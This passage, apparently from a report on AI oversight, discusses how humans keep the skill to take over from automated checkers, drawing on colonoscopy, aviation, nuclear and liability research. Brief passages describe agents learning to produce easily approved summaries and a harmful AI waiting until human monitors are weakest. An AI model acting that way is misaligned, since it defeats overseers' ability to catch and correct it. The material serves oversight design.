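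Hadfield (2023), in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, proposed another way to shut down advanced models, through a national register. Developers would confidentially tell a public agency about a model's training, abilities, test results and safeguards, and it would be illegal to buy, sell or give away an unregistered model. The agency could take a model off the market by removing it from the register. Customers would have to check the register, much as employers check that a new worker has a visa, so the government would not need a large police force to enforce the ban.

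Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, expects the agency to learn from the information it collects and gradually add requirements, until registration becomes licensing. Using this kind of switch would build public expertise instead of replacing it. But the switch is slow, and it works by removing a model's customers. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they were running on the company's own computers and had no customers.

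## What it takes to keep people able to take over

Even if a government funds its inspectors and a company keeps all its reviewers, both may find in an emergency that their people no longer catch problems they used to catch. The best-known evidence is the fall in adenoma detection among colonoscopy doctors who kept doing the same job in the same clinics.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI polyp-detection software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the clinics then used the software on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4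 percent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Proving that the doctors lost skill is much harder. Once the clinics had the AI software, the trial randomly assigned the days on which doctors used it, but all the clinics got it at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

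Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long each examination took, which could have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

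In the colonoscopies that used AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the software was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. It could also be because clinics had become busier and every examination less thorough, or because doctors had stopped searching carefully and relied on the software.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then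 fell to 36.3 percent. Once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations, 36.3 percent is no real improvement on 31.9 percent.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The trial also tested people after they had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had probably lost the habit of searching carefully more than the ability to do so, which is closer to complacency than to skill loss. A sudden breakdown resembles the Polish situation because it happens during ordinary use. Even a temporary lapse would do harm until people readjusted.

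The studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after AI arrived as before, so they may mainly have been missing small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave detection to a reliable tool can better use their attention elsewhere, such as on areas that are hard to see. This becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the Polish study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinical skill loss. The Polish result justifies a proper trial, but it is a poor basis for estimating how fast doctors lose their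 skills.

### Advice to pilots that nobody followed up

Airlines have faced the same problem for longer. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noted an increase in errors by pilots flying manually. It encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights, because constant use of automation does not maintain pilots' manual flying skills.

Three years later, the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, published an Inspector General audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. AINonline's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reports that the auditors found the FAA had no adequate way to assess how well pilots could fly manually or monitor the automation. AVweb's *FAA Rapped On Pilot Skills* reports that the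 FAA had also not checked whether pilots were flying manually more than before. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had worked.

Recent practice seems to matter. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a difficult manual approach better than total experience did, though this could partly reflect differences between pilots who get more practice and those who get less. They also cite simulator evidence that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than they keep the thinking skills that manual flying requires. A pilot could therefore fly a smooth approach in a test and still struggle to work out what to do when the automation fails.

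Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose the skill they need to take over. The aviation record shows that a regulator can accept this warning and issue sensible advice without finding out whether anyone follows it.

### Rules that require practice

To keep an active licence under US rules, a nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practises specified emergencies, in a simulator if necessary.

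Seven 8-hour shifts are 56 hours, about a ninth of a full-time quarter. Those hours alone are weak evidence that an operator can take over, since the operator could spend them watching the plant run itself. Operators use the simulator to practice for emergencies that hardly ever happen in a good plant, and the test shows whether the practice worked.

The rule for airline pilots is simpler. They must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Airlines can easily check this, but takeoffs and landings mostly exercise the handling skills that seem to last longest without practice.

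Gan and Gan suggest that any checking team could borrow the main parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and a supervised return for people who fall short. The software company could have its reviewers spend a tenth of their time reading changes before seeing the filter's result. That would take 5,000 of the team's 50,000 hours a year, or about $400,000 of its $4 million cost. This need not let extra errors through, because once the reviewer had finished, the filter would still block whatever it caught.

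A colonoscopy clinic can't do this as easily, because the doctor normally examines each patient only once. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, on ordinary patients or in simulation. They also want hospitals to report results with and without AI separately. Otherwise, good results with the software can hide a decline in what doctors find without it.

### Designing the work so that people keep thinking

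Practice sessions help little if people learn from the rest of their job to approve whatever they see. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They draw remedies from decades of research on automation, some for the developers who build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

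Developers can have users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. This makes it harder to defer to the agent and gives users a little practice each time. Developers can also let an agent finish a logical piece of work first, so that the user reviews one meaningful change instead of fifty small requests. Before a risky step, the software might ask the user what assumption their approval depends on.

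Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and have them regularly do the underlying task themselves. They can also make sure that whoever approves the agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. A reviewer with a target of 200 approvals a day will find it hard to be careful, however well the screen is designed.

Mitchell and colleagues also list warning signs. Review times may fall while approval rates stay the same, or reviewers may stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Measuring these signs is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers who knew that the company was timing them might leave each page open for longer.

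Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents without these measures, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also warn that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a sign of good work. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without much thought.

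That danger is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened. Their remedies come largely from other kinds of automation, and they call for tests of how well such measures work with agents. Early evidence suggests people may dislike features designed to stop them relying on AI too much, so developers who compete for users have some reason to leave these features out.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

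Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose competent overseers. The 2024 law gave most high-risk systems until August 2, 2026 to comply, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date by up to 16 months.

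Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they are still competent to work when the AI is unavailable. Suppose a hospital appoints an excellent radiologist to oversee its software, who then hardly reads a scan unaided for three years. A regulator could argue that the "necessary competence" in Article 26 has to last as long as the job does, but the article includes no test of whether the radiologist still has it. A rule like the one for reactor operators would fill that gap.

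### Making someone pay for lost skill

Another approach lets the organisation choose its own method but makes it pay for any harm that results. De Chiara, Manna and Singh model a professional who uses AI advice to decide whether to go ahead with something risky. The professional can pay to check whether the advice is reliable, but the check sometimes misses a mistake. De Chiara and colleagues find that a professional who is liable for harm to others has exactly the right incentives to check and to go ahead.

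Suppose an engineer uses AI to design a bridge component, and a faulty design would cause $1 million of damage to other people. One in 50 of the AI's designs is faulty, and a $5,000 check catches four in five of these faults. The check prevents $16,000 of damage on average, so an engineer who would have to pay for the damage will pay for the check. If the AI's developer pays for the damage instead, the engineer saves $5,000 by skipping the check, unless the risk to the engineer's reputation is reason enough to run it.

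If the AI improves until it makes a mistake in only 1 design in 500, the check prevents just $1,600 of damage, and even a fully liable engineer will sensibly stop checking. At that point De Chiara and colleagues would make the developer liable. Customers can't see how much a developer has spent on accuracy, so only liability gives the developer a reason to spend more. They also find that better human checkers can lead a developer to invest less in accuracy, so human skill and machine quality are partial substitutes for the developer too.

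The model treats the engineer's ability to spot mistakes as fixed, so it doesn't cover skill that fades. Liability gives operators good reason to check today's designs, but a weaker reason to preserve a skill they may need only in a rare breakdown years from now, especially if they could go bankrupt before paying for all the damage.

Insurers could help, because they can examine skill that customers can't see. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, starts from the idea that a firm with skilled people expects to cause fewer losses, so it can afford to promise customers larger damages. A large promise is then a sign of skill. But if an insurer pays most of the damages and charges skilled and unskilled firms the same premium, the promise costs both kinds of firm nearly the same, and customers learn very little from it.

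In Bauer's model, a promise's value as evidence of a firm's skill equals the firm's own money plus the insurer's money multiplied by the chance that an audit reveals the firm's true skill. For a firm with $1 million of its own and a $9 million policy whose premiums just cover expected claims, that value is $1 million if the insurer never audits, $5.5 million if the audit works half the time, and $10 million if it always works. A bigger policy from an insurer that doesn't audit doesn't widen the range of contracts over which customers can tell skilled firms from unskilled ones.

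*The Institutional Window*, a companion paper by Bauer, finds the same weakness in Britain's National Health Service. A shared fund pays the damages, and each provider's contribution doesn't reflect its own skill, so liability can't show which providers have kept their skills.

Some insurers began excluding harm caused by generative AI from their general liability policies in January 2026, while others started selling specific AI cover. Bauer expects auditors to look at training logs, emergency drills and staff rosters. Auditors could tell from these whether a firm practises, but a test of how staff perform unaided would be better evidence that the practice works.

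### How large a reserve has to be

A detection floor directly sets a minimum standard for how well people check without the filter. People need to be above that floor when the filter breaks down, because their skill can keep fading until new training takes effect.

Gan and Gan work through an example in which an organisation needs a skill level of 1 during a breakdown, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training helps. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To have 1 left at the last of those decisions, it must start with

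1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 percent more than it needs.

The same calculation works for a floor of 50 percent. In Gan and Gan's model, people need a skill level of 2.46 to catch half of all errors without the checker while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound work. The table compares two organisations when the checker fails, one with exactly that skill level and one with 1.372 times as much.

| Periods since the breakdown began | Errors caught, starting at the floor | Errors caught, starting with the full reserve |
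|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 44% | 53% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |

An inspector who tested the first organisation on the day of the breakdown would pass it, although it fails the standard one period later. The inspector would have to require about 60 percent in advance to guarantee 50 percent throughout, or about 75 percent if training took eight periods to help instead of four.

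The reserve can be smaller if trained people are already on their way, or if checking by hand during the breakdown keeps everyone in practice. The second seems likely for many jobs, since people would suddenly have to do all the checking themselves. But they would be practicing on live cases, when their mistakes do the most harm.

### Testing people with planted errors

A minimum standard for human performance has to be tested, but a good filter leaves too few real errors to test people on. An organisation can instead plant known errors among sound work, as it would to keep reviewers alert. It then hides the filter's verdicts and measures how often people catch the planted errors and how often they wrongly flag sound work.

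Gan and Gan combine the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. Reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work have a d′ of 1.645. Its square is 2.71, of which 0.25 comes from the elementary tests that anyone could run. The remaining 2.46 is their trained skill.

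The squared scores of the people and the filter can be added together. Suppose the filter, tested alone on the same cases, has a squared score of 6.25, enough to catch about 80 percent of errors. The people and the filter together should then score 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96, enough to catch 91 percent. If together they catch only 85 percent, either the two tend to miss the same errors or the people are deferring to the filter. A drop in the filter's score when it is tested alone can also reveal a failure that nobody has noticed.

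Such tests are less precise than they look. With 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, an organisation could easily tell a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90 percent. It could not reliably detect a 15 percent loss of skill in the first team, which would lower its detection rate from 50 to about 45 percent. To detect that decline, it would need more cases, pooled results from many reviewers, or a longer gap between tests.

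A more basic limit is that people can plant only the errors they think of. A team might become excellent at finding planted security flaws and still miss an unfamiliar kind. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the cases they would face in a breakdown. Those cases may be unfamiliar if the filter failed because the work had changed.

The results are most useful if someone acts on them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors should get a break, a different task or more training. If reviewers could be fired for missing them, they would have a strong reason to tell each other which errors were planted.

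### What a floor costs

In Gan and Gan's simulation, a 50 percent floor doesn't raise the total cost of harm, practice and training with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them would keep enough skill anyway. With the strongest checker, the floor raises that total by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 per period. This is still a third lower than the total with the middle checker, so a company that upgraded from the middle checker to the strongest could meet the floor and keep most of the reduction.

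The 15 percent is probably too low for many real organisations, because the simulation assumes that new training takes effect in the next period. A longer wait would require the larger reserve. A stricter floor would also require more skill. Catching 90 percent of errors without the checker takes more than three times as much as catching half.

In the simulation, a floor makes a fully liable organisation worse off, because that organisation had already found the balance with the lowest cost. A floor makes sense if the estimates behind that balance could be wrong. It protects organisations that don't know how often their filter will fail or whether errors will become more common when it does, and few know either. It also protects outsiders when the organisation bears only part of the harm, though such an organisation will resist it more. With the strongest checker, the same floor adds 0.190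 to the organisation's own cost if it bears 30 percent of the harm, compared with 0.106 if it is fully liable.

### Why practice may have to increase

People could need even more practice as machines improve, if they learn mainly from the machine's failures. *The Institutional Window* uses a formula with rough inputs to estimate the share of cases people must work themselves to keep their skill. Software developers would have to work 75 percent of cases, assuming their AI fails in 30 percent. Radiologists would have to work 92 percent, assuming a failure rate of 10 percent. Halving the assumed rate of forgetting lowers these figures only to 60 and 85 percent.

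Those numbers seem too pessimistic. They imply that almost no organisation could use good AI and keep its people skilled. With the radiology numbers, people would have to work about half of all cases even if nearly every case contained a failure. Reactor operators can keep an active licence by working about a ninth of full-time hours, and they still have to pass a test every year. Their jobs differ from radiology, and they get extra training, but such training can make up for fewer hours on the job because a simulator can produce ten emergencies in an afternoon.

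An organisation can therefore introduce failures to replace those its machine no longer produces. If a hospital planted enough difficult cases that half of all the cases its radiologists handled contained an AI mistake, the formula's result would fall from 92 to 69 percent.

The requirement would also be lower if people learned a lot from checking correct results. Bauer doubts that they do, and cites a study of inexperienced mammogram readers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of scans they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. This shows how easily a wrong suggestion misleads people, not how much they learn from checking correct ones. Bauer says how much they learn this way is the most valuable number in the model to measure directly.

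### When an organisation can manage without a reserve

Some organisations need hardly any human reserve, because they have another way to stay safe while the filter is down. The most obvious is a second automated checker, provided the two fail independently. If each is down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.01 percent of the time. But a single power cut can stop both if they depend on the same data centre. Two checkers can also miss the same errors, for example because both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

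An organisation can also accept more false alarms during a breakdown. In Gan and Gan's example, if people wrongly flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5, the organisation with the middle checker catches 79 percent of errors instead of 50. The skill needed for a 90 percent floor also falls by roughly half. At the software company, which reviews about 8,300 changes a month, reviewers would hold up about 1,250 more sound changes each month. The company could tolerate that for a few weeks, but programmers would soon ask for exceptions.

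Delay and suspension avoid relying on tired or unpractised people. They matter most against an AI system that is trying to cause harm, because it could wait until human checkers are weakest. Catching 99 percent of its attempts without a monitor would take more than six times the skill of the organisation with the middle checker, even before allowing for kinds of attack that nobody had trained for. Stopping the system until the monitor works again is much cheaper.

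But the organisation has to know that its filter has failed and be able to stop work. A hospital can't postpone an emergency operation. A software company can postpone a release, but it may not do so for long. If the filter is still down after a week, managers will be tempted to let the reviewers approve changes by hand, and the company will then depend on the skills it had decided it could do without.
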